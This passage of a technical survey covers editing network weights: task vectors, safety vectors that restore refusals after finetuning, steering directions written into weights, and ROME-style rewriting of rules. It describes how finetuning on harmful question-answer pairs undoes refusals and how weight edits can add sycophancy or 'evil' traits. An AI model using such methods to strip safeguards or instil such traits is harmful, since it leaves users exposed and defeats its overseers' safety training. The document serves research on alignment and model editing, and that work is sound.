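Subtracting a finetuned model's own task vector once only restores the untuned model, as in the two-weight classifier for shape and colour. For any strength λ,

θ_finetuned − λτ = θ_untuned + (1 − λ)τ

A finetuned model's vector is its weights minus the untuned model's. Subtracting λ times this vector from the finetuned model, with λ above 1, gives the same weights as subtracting λ − 1 times the vector from the untuned model, so the negation experiments are also experiments on finetuned models. GPT-2 finetuned on toxic comments produced toxic passages 57% of the time. Subtracting its vector once returns the rate to the untuned model's 4.8%, and subtracting somewhat more lowers it to 0.8%. Giving the model a new rule requires a vector from another finetune.

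The obvious plan is to subtract the old vector and add the new one. At full strength, however,

θ_finetuned − τ_old + τ_new = θ_untuned + τ_new

which is simply the second finetuned model, and the editor already has that. The exchange is useful only if the first finetune also taught something worth keeping, in which case subtracting all of τ_old throws that away too.

Adding the new vector without subtracting the old one may not override the old rule. In the two-weight classifier, adding the vector for the shape rule, (1.8, 0), to the finetuned weights gives (2.1, 2.2). This scores −0.1 on the conflicting input (1, −1), so the output still narrowly follows colour. Adding the vector twice gives (3.9, 2.2) and a score of 1.7, which follows shape. In a deep network, doubling a vector can badly damage other behaviour.

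The editor needs a vector that contains the difference between the two rules and little else. The bracketed term in the analogy formula suggests a way to get one. The editor finetunes two copies of a model on the same task, one with data that teach the unwanted rule and one with data that teach the wanted rule, and subtracts one copy's weights from the other's. Whatever the copies have in common roughly cancels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this method for writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, adding the difference between models trained on contrasting styles to a base model at an adjustable strength. But someone who can train a copy with the wanted rule could just use that copy, so the subtraction is useful only if the same difference also works in other finetuned models.

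Ilharco and colleagues did edit some finetuned models with vectors from other models. They took T5 models finetuned on four language tasks, tried vectors from 427 public models on each, and used held-out data to choose the best. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The aim was to improve performance on the same task, so the experiment provides little evidence about changing a rule.

They also found that subtraction works worst where finetuning had improved accuracy least. They attribute this to the model having little left to learn about a behaviour it already shows strongly, which makes the vector's direction less clear. This is a problem for any rule the model had before finetuning. In such cases, they suggest training a copy of the model to make more errors and adding part of the resulting weight change.

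### Safety vectors

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, started from finetuned models and tried to keep what those models had learned. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and finetuning them on quite harmless data often weakens the refusals. The researchers treat the finetuned weights as a sum of a useful change and a loss of safety:

θ_finetuned = θ_chat + δ_skill − λδ_safe

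If this is right, adding some multiple of δ_safe should repair the model without touching the skill.

Subtracting the base model from the chat model wouldn't isolate the safety vector, δ_safe, because chat training teaches helpfulness and safety together. The researchers instead finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted this unsafe copy from the original. This makes δ_safe a negated task vector for answering harmful questions. They made one version for LoRA and one for full finetuning, and added the vector at half strength to models finetuned for five tasks: following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, writing code, and solving mathematics problems.

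The table shows the share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over the five models. The last column shows the result for the chat model before any of this finetuning.

| Test | LoRA | LoRA + vector | Full finetuning | Full + vector | Original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 33.6% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| HarmfulQA | 18.2% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 29.7% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
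| DangerousQA | 7.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The first row is the weakest evidence because the 100 questions used to make the vector came from CatQA. Averaged over the other three tests, harmful answers fell from 9.2% to about 1.5% after full finetuning. For LoRA, the best result was a fall from 18.6% to 5.1%, which required the extra step of deleting a random 30% of the finetuning's weight changes and scaling up the rest before adding the vector.

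The edit slightly lowered scores on the tasks the models had been finetuned for, with an average relative drop of 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full finetuning. The LoRA coding model lost the most, going from 15.9% to 14.6% on a programming test. It was also the hardest to repair, and still gave harmful answers to 21% of the CatQA questions after the edit.

The repair only partly carried over to other languages. The LoRA models' rate of harmful answers fell from 53.6% to 27.4% on a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, and from 55.1% to 37.8% on a Chinese translation. The original chat model's rates were 10.2% and 15.3%, respectively.

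Of the task-vector experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that an editor can reverse one effect of finetuning and keep the rest, and the same vector worked on five different models. But the chat model had already followed the target rule before finetuning, so the edit didn't have to install a new one. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the rule only on harmful questions. A model that refused anything faintly suspicious would do well on all four of these tests and score almost as well in mathematics and programming. Testing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would show whether the edit had restored the old rule or produced a cruder one.

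### Why task vectors interfere

The sum θ_chat + δ_skill − λδ_safe assumes that the parts of a weight change act separately. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what this requires. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and θ₀ for the untuned weights. The network is weight-disentangled for two tasks if, over some range of strengths α₁ and α₂,

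f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) when x belongs to task 1

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) when x belongs to task 2

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) for all other inputs

Ideally, each vector changes the network's behaviour only on its own task's inputs. The disentanglement error measures how far a real network falls short of this by counting how often its predictions with both vectors added differ from its predictions with only the relevant one. For CLIP, this error is small near the untuned weights and grows when the vectors' strengths exceed 1. That explains why Ilharco and colleagues often got close to their best results with a strength (λ) between 0.3 and 0.5.

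A first-order approximation shows where interference comes from:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. The second task's vector doesn't change the output for an input x from the first task if τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀) is zero. This happens when τ₂ changes only weights that don't matter for x or when its effects cancel. If both tasks rely on the same internal features, the product is unlikely to be zero. Ilharco and colleagues had found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, but those for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, are more alike.

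Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues finetuned the smallest of their image networks from random weights. It reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as before any training. Researchers don't yet know which features of pretraining matter (*Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, 2025).

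The definition assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a rule. Digits and satellite photographs meet this condition, but two rules for sorting the same pictures do not, and they conflict on some of those pictures. In the two-weight classifier, the gradient of the score is the input itself, (shape, colour). Every input has a colour, so a vector that changes the colour weight changes every score. Disentanglement cannot stop the two rules from interacting, and an editor wouldn't want it to, because the new rule has to override the old one. It can protect the network's other skills during such an edit, but it doesn't ensure that the edit will work.

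### Finetuning for cleaner vectors

The first remedy for interference was to finetune a linearised network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced CLIP with the first-order approximation above and trained that, so the output changed linearly with the weights. Compared with ordinary finetuning, this raised accuracy after adding weight differences by up to 5.8 percentage points. After subtracting them, accuracy on the unwanted tasks was up to 13.1 points lower than with ordinary finetuning, with a similar loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The benefit was smaller for larger models.

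Even in a linearised network, a vector can still change the model's outputs on inputs from any task, as Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) point out in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*. The two-weight classifier, for example, is linear, but its vectors affect its outputs on all inputs. The paper's method, TaLoS, trains only the weights to which the untuned model's outputs are least sensitive, and freezes the other 90 to 99%. It measures sensitivity by the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers.

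This works without data from other tasks because the least sensitive weights are largely the same for every task. Deleting the 10% of weights that mattered least for one task barely changed performance on the others. Small changes to many such weights can still combine to give the network a new skill.

The table shows their results for a small CLIP model and a large T5 model. "Addition" is average accuracy with all the vectors added. "Negation" is accuracy on the task that the edit tries to remove, so lower is better. Every method kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task. The untuned models averaged 47.7% (CLIP) and 51.7% (T5) on the target tasks.

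| Model | Finetuning | Addition | Negation | Time per training step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 71.3% | 24.0% | 0.37 s | 6.5 GiB |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Linearised | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.70 s | 10.2 GiB |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | TaLoS | 79.7% | 11.0% | 0.16 s | 4.7 GiB |
| T5-Large | Ordinary | 75.4% | 41.5% | 0.99 s | 30.0 GiB |
| T5-Large | Linearised | 69.4% | 41.4% | 1.89 s | 35.1 GiB |
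| T5-Large | TaLoS | 79.1% | 37.2% | 0.49 s | 12.1 GiB |

TaLoS matches or beats linearised finetuning with a fraction of the computing resources. But no method removes much from the language model, where the best lowers performance on the target task only from 51.7% to 37.2%. Iurada and colleagues conclude that it is harder to remove a language task without harming others than to remove an image task. The weak language-model result matters more than the gains on CLIP because most of the rules that people want to change in 2026 are in language models.

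Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, blame interference on shared features and add a penalty to finetuning:

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

Here ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of ΔW to be perpendicular to each other, which also tends to make the vectors for different tasks perpendicular. On the largest CLIP model, it raised accuracy after addition from 84.1% to 88.2%, and the combined model performed as well as the separate finetuned ones. This seems to be partly because the separate models got worse, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that interference has almost vanished. Dividing the combined accuracy by the relative accuracy gives a rough estimate of the separate models' accuracy, which falls from about 94% without the penalty to 88% with it.

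All three methods apply while the vector is being made, so they can improve a vector that an editor plans to add, but they can't clean up a network that someone else has already finetuned in the ordinary way.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation*, work on finished models. They take the difference δ between a model's current weights and the untuned ones, divide it into blocks, and give each block its own scaling factor:

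θ_new = θ + Λδ

where Λ holds the factors. They then train the factors on data, recompute δ and repeat the process a few times. This is halfway between a weight edit and further training, since an optimiser runs on the finished model but can adjust only a few numbers. On 20 CLIP models, each finetuned for one dataset, the average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 82.7%.

That gain is tiny, but separate factors could in principle do what a single λ can't. In the two-weight classifier, δ is (0.1, 2.0). Scaling its shape entry by 17 and its colour entry by −1, then adding the result to the finetuned weights (0.3, 2.2), gives the target, (2.0, 0.2). This works because each weight handles one cue, whereas a block in a real network probably handles a mixture. Training the factors to do this would also require examples in which the cues conflict. Wang and colleagues trained them for higher accuracy on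 the original task, which doesn't penalise relying on a cue that works there.

### Changed scores and changed rules

Most of these experiments report accuracy on a task, and a model can lose accuracy without losing the ability behind it. A model that could no longer tell the ten handwritten digits apart would be right about 10% of the time, but after negation the largest CLIP model was right only 2.7% of the time. Its answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture, or it couldn't avoid the right one so consistently. Similarly, when the editor subtracted the finetuning twice, the two-weight classifier still used colour, but in reverse. "Forgetting", the usual word for such results, is therefore misleading here.

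Ilharco and colleagues came closest to a conflict test. They wrote the wrong scene names across photographs of scenes, finetuned CLIP to report the written words, and subtracted the resulting vector from the untuned model. The larger models became much worse at reading the words, with little change on ImageNet. Each picture has two possible answers, the word and the scene, so the same pictures could have been used to test whether the model switched from one to the other. But the reported score counts only answers that match the word, so it measures the written word's loss of influence but not what replaced it.

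The toxicity and safety experiments measure behaviour on open-ended prompts, which is closer to testing a rule, and the safety vector also worked on questions outside the set used to make it. These experiments show that subtraction can suppress a tendency, or restore an earlier one, in language models from 2019 to 2023. None of the edits was shown to replace a finetuned network's rule with a different, chosen one when the two rules conflict in both directions.

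Testing this would take little compute. It would require three finetuned copies of an image classifier: one trained on animal photographs with a pasted box whose position indicates the class, one on the same photographs with the boxes placed at random, and one on vehicle photographs with informative boxes. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's should give a difference that contains the change from following the box to following the object. This difference could be added to the vehicle classifier, which would then be tested on images where the box and the vehicle indicate different classes. The results would show whether the rule had changed and whether the classifier could still recognise vehicles.

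## Can a direction found in a network's activations be written into its weights?

Making a task vector takes at least one finetuning run. Making a steering vector takes less compute, because the editor only runs the existing model on text that shows the behaviour and text that doesn't, then compares the activations. Several recent methods turn the resulting direction into a permanent change to the weights.

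These edits can strongly raise or lower traits such as sycophancy. However, nearly all the tests used released chat models, often prompted to show the trait, so the tests are weak evidence about rules a model learned in a particular finetune.

### From two averages to a direction

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a typical target. Researchers collect sycophantic and plain answers from a model and record the activations at some layer for each. They average these over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in each group:

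s = (mean activation, sycophantic answers) − (mean activation, plain answers)

Whatever the two groups share roughly cancels. Dividing s by its length gives a direction d of length 1. For any activations h, multiplying the matching entries of d and h and adding the results gives dᵀh, which measures how far h points along d. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, d will partly be a direction for answer length.

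Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give a reason for taking averages. They build on a proof that changing a transformer block's weights can exactly reproduce the effect of an instruction in the prompt, but that each token needs a different change. If the editor wants one vector for all tokens, the average of the individual differences has the smallest squared error. This makes averaging sensible, but it doesn't show that one vector is enough, because the average has the smallest error even when the individual differences have little in common.

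### Storing a change of scale

A matrix W that writes to the residual stream contributes h = Wz, where z is its input. The part of h that lies along d is d(dᵀh). Turning that part up or down by a fraction a gives

h′ = h ± a·d(dᵀh) = Wz ± a·ddᵀWz = (W ± a·ddᵀW)z

so an editor can get the same effect by storing a new matrix:

W′ = W ± a·ddᵀW

The plus sign strengthens the component of W's output along d, and the minus sign weakens it. With a minus sign and a = 1, the edit removes that component completely. The edit is rank-one, meaning it changes the output along a single direction, in proportion to a single feature of the input.

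Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), d is (1, 0) and a is 0.5. Then ddᵀW keeps the first row of W and replaces the second with zeros. Subtracting half of it from W gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 3). For the input (1, 1), the old matrix gives (3, 3) and the new one gives (1.5, 3).

Scaling can't create a feature that is absent. The input (1, −2) gives (0, −6) before and after the edit, for any value of a, because the output has no component along d. Scaling can strengthen the opposite of the intended behaviour. The input (−1, 0) gives (−2, 0), and an edit with the plus sign changes this to (−3, 0).

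Glass and colleagues used the plus sign to shorten the answers of five instruction-tuned models. They found d by comparing requests for long explanations with and without an added instruction to be very brief. The average answer fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. They had to choose a separate strength for each layer because a = 1 in every layer produced degenerate text in early trials. Every test prompt also asked for a very brief summary, so the edit amplified brevity that was already requested. The result doesn't show that the edit would make the models brief without such a request.

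### Why a constant push does not fit

Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every input, and no change to W alone can do that. In the example above, adding (1, 0) to the output gives (4, 3) for the input (1, 1) and (−2, −3) for the input (−1, −1). But any matrix that gives (4, 3) for (1, 1) must give (−4, −3) for (−1, −1).

A bias could store the push, but Google's Gemma 3 models have no bias where Mazzawi and colleagues needed one. They therefore looked for the matrix change that came closest to producing the push on typical inputs. In the two-number example, if the typical input is (1, 1), adding 0.5 to both entries in the first row of W gives that input the right push. The same change gives (1, −1) no push and pushes (−1, −1) in the opposite direction.

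Mazzawi and colleagues wrote whole instructions into the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. After an edit based on ten examples, the model multiplied lists of three single-digit numbers without being told to, and got all the test cases right. They also wrote in a made-up dictionary of 32 entries. The model recalled 91% of the entries when the questions used the same wordings that were used to build the edit, but only 42.7% when the wordings were new.

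### A case with finetuned models

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) edited Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had finetuned to imitate its reasoning model, R1. These models sometimes reason too briefly and get easy problems wrong. To find a direction for reasoning length, the researchers subtracted average activations for reasoning under 100 tokens from those for reasoning over 1,000 tokens. They then ranked the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by how strongly their average output pointed toward short reasoning. They removed the component along this direction from the weights of the top 2% of heads, which changed about 0.1% of the model's weights.

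The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 82.3% to 89.0%. The shortest 5% of its reasoning traces on that test grew from an average of 73 tokens to 93, while reasoning across all the tests became only 3.6% longer. Accuracy on the hardest problems barely changed in any of the three models.

Steering the smallest model toward longer reasoning with a constant push had lowered its GSM8K score by about 10 points, whereas the weight edit raised its score from 79.2% to 83.3%. Removing one component from a few heads evidently has a different effect from pushing every layer in the opposite direction. The experiment doesn't show whether the models' brief reasoning came from DeepSeek's finetuning or was already present before it.

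### Steer2Edit: choosing where and how strongly to edit

Much the same team generalised this approach. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, give every attention head and every MLP neuron its own rank-one edit:

ΔW = λ·u·kᵀ

For an input z, this adds λ(kᵀz)u to the output. The vector u sets the direction of the change, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ scales it.

The edit should change only the behaviour that d represents, so u must be d. Sun and colleagues choose k so that the edit is strong on inputs where the component already writes strongly along d. They prove that k = Wᵀd, scaled to length 1, maximises the correlation between the edit's strength and how strongly the component writes along d. Each edit is therefore a multiple of ddᵀW, the same form as before.

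The strength depends on the expected input μ, which is the component's average input over a sample of text. The method computes the cosine of the angle between d and the component's output for that input:

g = cos(d, Wμ)

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / r

The editor chooses the threshold t and the divisor r. The edit strengthens components that usually write along d, weakens those that usually write against it, and leaves those with |g| below t unchanged. In the example with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), an expected input of (1, 1) gives a g of about 0.71. If t and r are both 0.5, λ is about 0.41, and the output for (1, 1) moves from (3, 3) to about (3.56, 3).

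When applied to truthfulness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 40.3% to 53.1%. Its score on a second test of factual accuracy rose from 41.5% to 54.2%, but its average over three tests of general ability fell from 65.8% to 62.7%.

The results on reasoning length are less convincing. Sun and colleagues say that Steer2Edit shortens reasoning at comparable accuracy, but in the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the shorter reasoning seems to have lowered accuracy considerably. Their edit brought the average down to 3,467 tokens with 79.0% accuracy, while a variant with a different k, which shortened the reasoning much less, averaged 5,351 tokens and 88.0%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the edit scored 44.4% and the variant 67.5%.

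In the truthfulness experiment, using the expected input itself as k gave nearly the same TruthfulQA score, 50.4%, but general ability collapsed to 25.3%. An edit that responds to the average input is active on almost every input, including those it isn't meant to change.

### Training-free task vectors

A scaling edit is weak where a matrix writes little along d, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add a trait. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, also start from a steering direction but choose k differently. Their method splits W into simple pieces, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

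W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the input along one direction vᵢ and writes along another, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The directions vᵢ are perpendicular to each other. The edit keeps the reading directions and their strengths, but sends everything to d:

q = sign(μᵀv₁)σ₁v₁ + sign(μᵀv₂)σ₂v₂ + …

W′ = W + α·d·qᵀ

The expected input μ determines only the signs, which make every piece push toward the trait, or not at all, when the input is μ. This is because qᵀμ is the sum of the terms σᵢ|μᵀvᵢ|, none of which can be negative. Without the signs, some pieces would push toward the trait and others away from it. An input very different from μ can still be pushed in the wrong direction.

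If a matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the expected input μ is (2, −1) and d is (0, 1), then the expected output is (6, −1), which points slightly away from the trait. Scaling with the plus sign and a = 1 moves the output further away, to (6, −2). In the training-free method, q is (3, −1) and qᵀμ is 7, so an α of 0.04 moves the output towards the trait, to (6, −0.72).

The matrix dqᵀ has the same overall size as W, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries, so an α of 0.04 changes W by 4% of its size. Perin and colleagues used α values from 0.03 to 0.05 and edited only the attention output matrices in 6 to 17 neighbouring layers. If two traits have the same μ, adding their weight edits is the same as adding their steering vectors.

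### The comparison on Llama and Qwen

Perin and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using three traits: "evil", hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy. To build each direction, they paired 20 questions with five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. To test suppression, they again gave the models prompts that encouraged the trait, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers from 0 to 100.

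The table gives trait scores after suppression, so lower is better. "Task vector" means subtracting a task vector for the trait, and "contrastive" means subtracting the difference in weights between copies finetuned to show the trait and copies finetuned to avoid it.

| Model and trait | No edit | Activation steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
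| Llama, evil | 95.42 | 58.67 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 8.59 | 1.64 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.53 | 79.13 | 5.31 | 1.85 | 26.02 | 3.26 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.06 | 53.65 | 5.31 | 14.62 | 32.29 | 24.91 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.85 | 12.77 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 24.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.94 | 38.61 | 34.31 | 0.14 | 33.66 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.72 | 10.88 | 3.69 | 3.14 | 10.48 | 5.79 |

The next table shows how each edit affected general ability. Each cell gives the percentage score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, followed by the score on GSM8K.

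| Model and trait | No edit | Activation steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 68.3 / 77.1 | 68.7 / 74.9 | 63.6 / 77.1 | 68.3 / 76.7 | 67.6 / 75.9 | 68.4 / 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 68.3 / 77.1 | 67.2 / 77.3 | 64.4 / 75.4 | 68.5 / 78.5 | 67.4 / 75.6 | 64.2 / 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 68.3 / 77.1 | 68.1 / 76.3 | 62.2 / 72.8 | 68.4 / 77.0 | 67.0 / 76.7 | 68.0 / 77.6 |
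| Qwen, evil | 71.8 / 78.5 | 71.6 / 78.3 | 69.9 / 75.7 | 71.5 / 77.6 | 71.7 / 79.7 | 70.9 / 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 71.8 / 78.5 | 71.0 / 74.3 | 24.1 / 0.8 | 69.7 / 72.6 | 71.9 / 76.7 | 71.4 / 74.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 71.8 / 78.5 | 71.5 / 75.6 | 69.4 / 72.7 | 71.7 / 78.7 | 71.7 / 79.8 | 71.4 / 80.4 |

The training-free edit has the best overall record. Steer2Edit suppresses three of the six traits more strongly, but it lowers the Llama model's MMLU score by 4 to 6 points. In the hallucination test, it reduced Qwen's MMLU score to 24.1%, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions, so the trait score of 34.31 comes from a model that no longer works.

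The training-free edit can also add traits. When nothing in the prompt called for sycophancy, the edit raised Llama's sycophancy score from 3.60 to 94.64, while activation steering raised it to 63.86 and Steer2Edit to 81.44. A humour edit raised the same model's humour score from 0.05 to 79.16, with almost no change in its MMLU or GSM8K scores.

The suppression results are somewhat unfair to steering. The researchers tuned each method's strength for adding a trait, then reversed the sign to suppress it. They also applied steering to one layer but the training-free edit to several. In a fairer test, with both methods at layer 16 and a range of strengths, the training-free edit still changed the trait more for a given drop in MMLU score. Perin and colleagues attribute this to the change being in the weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because a program could compute αd(qᵀz) while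 the model runs and get identical outputs. More likely, the edit does better because the amount it adds along d varies with the input.

### What the trait scores establish

The unedited Llama model scored 0.00 for "evil" without a prompt that encouraged evil behaviour. The 95.42 in the table came from the prompt, so the edit mostly stopped the model from playing a role that the prompt had given it. This change in behaviour is real and could be useful, but no finetune had taught the model to be evil, and the experiment didn't replace one learned rule with another.

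The effects were much smaller on standard tests not drawn from the trait prompts. On three tests of whether Llama goes along with a user's stated opinion, the sycophancy edit lowered the scores from 95.3% to 92.1%, from 91.2% to 88.2% and from 83.5% to 75.3%. On the graded prompts, the score had dropped from 92 to 15. For Qwen, the score on political opinions didn't fall.

The edits also affected traits they didn't target. In Qwen, the edit against hallucination cut the evil score from 69.85 to 0.02 and the sycophancy score from 64.72 to 6.61. This may be because the hallucination direction, which the researchers built by contrasting odd system prompts, partly represents obedience to such prompts. That can't fully explain the results, because the edit against evil in Llama left hallucination at 93.79. Testing the edited models with harmless instructions, such as a request to talk like a pirate,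 would help check this explanation.

A low sycophancy score is also ambiguous, because a model that contradicts everybody might get one too.

### Directions for two competing cues

In the two-weight classifier for shape and colour, this kind of edit could change the rule learned in finetuning. Finetuning left the shape and colour weights at (0.3, 2.2), and the target was (2.0, 0.2). Suppose an earlier layer passes shape and colour along unchanged. Editing that layer to reduce the colour direction by 91% and make the shape direction 6.7 times as strong has the same effect as switching to the target weights. Scaling is enough here because the finetuned classifier still gives shape a little weight.

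The difficulty is finding the two directions. If the editor contrasts class A with class B in the finetuning data, where shape and colour always agree, the difference of means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which mixes the two cues equally. The conflicting inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have no component along this direction, so scaling it by any amount leaves their scores at −1.9 and 1.9, and the classifier still sorts them by colour.

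With examples of all four combinations of colour and shape, grouping by colour gives (0, 2) and grouping by shape gives (2, 0), which are the directions needed for the edit. So these methods avoid a training run, but they still require examples in which the cues conflict.

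## Can a rule be found in the network and rewritten directly?

An edit along a steering direction strengthens or weakens a behaviour wherever the edited layers produce it. Locate-then-edit methods are more specific. Researchers find where the network turns one input pattern into one response, then change the weights there so that the same pattern produces a different response. They have used these methods to change single facts in language models and the effect of single visual cues in image classifiers.

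In November 2026, a group at MIT used a large language model to do all of the finding and rewriting. The model repaired a failing game-playing network and stopped a small language model from repeating itself. Neither network had been finetuned to follow a known rule.

### A weight matrix as a lookup table

Locate-then-edit methods treat a weight matrix W as a lookup table. The input k, or key, represents a pattern such as the name "Eiffel Tower", and the output Wk, or value, is what the layer retrieves for it. To change an entry, the editor picks a new value v and replaces W with a matrix W′ such that W′k = v. Many matrices satisfy this equation, so the editor looks for the one that least changes the values retrieved for other keys.

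The best-known solution is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022):

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the new value minus the current one. C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over many keys from ordinary text, so it reflects which keys the layer usually receives, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on those keys.

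Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, k is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k is (1, 0), the denominator is 1 and Λ is (−1, 1), which gives

W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. But it also changes the output for inputs that partly resemble k. For example, (1, 1) used to give (1, 1) and now gives (0, 2).

C matters when keys overlap. If the layer's usual keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), then C is [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and C⁻¹k is (1, −1). The same formula now gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which still turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) but leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The edit also changes the output for (0, 1), but the layer never receives that key.

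To find the right layer, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name until GPT-2 XL no longer gave the right answer, then restored the model's activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Among the MLP layers, the strongest effects came from the middle of the network, at the last token of the name. They took the key vector k from there and used an optimiser to find a value vector v that made the model give the new answer. The method therefore needs a little optimisation, but only of v.

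In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer does little to predict which layer is best to edit. A successful edit at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the network stored the fact there.

### Rewriting a rule from one example

The formula can also change a rule. The finetuned shape-and-colour classifier has weights (0.3, 2.2) and gives the conflicting input (1, −1) a score of −1.9. The target classifier gives it 1.8. With k = (1, −1), v = 1.8 and C the identity matrix, Λ is 3.7 / 2 = 1.85. The edit adds 1.85 times (1, −1) to the weights, making them (2.15, 0.35).

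| Input | Finetuned | Edited | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| (1, −1) | −1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

One conflicting example is enough to replace the colour rule with the shape rule because the other conflicting input, (−1, 1), is −k, so correcting one corrects the other. Two photographs with conflicting cues have no such simple relation. In a deep network, the result depends on whether the key represents the cue in general or mostly that particular picture. If it mostly represents the picture, the edit only adds an exception to the old rule.

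Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tried this on real images in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), using the same form of update that ROME later used. They edited an ImageNet classifier that had trouble with vehicles on snow. For the edit, they used a picture of a vehicle on a road and a copy with the road replaced by snow. They took the key from the snowy area and the value from the original road, so that the edited layer responded to snow as it had to road. The classifier then did better on vehicles in snow, including kinds of vehicle not in the example.

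They also edited a CLIP model that called household objects "iPod" when someone stuck a label with that word on them. The edit made the layer treat the written word like a blank surface, so the model based its answer on the object. Subtracting a task vector can make a model worse at reading words, but unlike this edit, it doesn't specify what should take their place.

The improvement on other kinds of vehicle is good evidence that the edit changed a rule and not just one answer. However, nobody had finetuned these ready-made classifiers to acquire the unwanted rule. A classifier that treats snow as road may also lose a useful clue for recognising ski slopes or snowploughs.

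### Two goals in a maze

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned two goals while controlling a mouse that earned a reward for reaching cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to the corner both worked. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

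The researchers found 11 channels in a middle layer that tracked the cheese's position. A channel is a grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often drew the mouse to a place they chose, though this worked better for some places than others. They also computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese in one maze. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese.

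The maze study shows that researchers can find part of a goal inside a network and redirect it, which is a small step toward retargeting a network's search, as an earlier proposal suggested. But the network had been through only one round of training, and all these interventions changed its activations and left the stored rule as it was.

### A language model as the editor

In all of this work, people chose where in the network to look. Takehi and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra choose. In eight experiments, Astra read, repaired or wrote other networks. They call this weight-space programming. The table compares Astra's two successful repairs.

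| | Car policy | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 171,664 weights | About 800 million weights |
| Earlier training | Reinforcement learning on a physics game | Released language model, probably post-trained |
| What Astra could read | All the weights as text, and one recorded failure | The weights, through Python |
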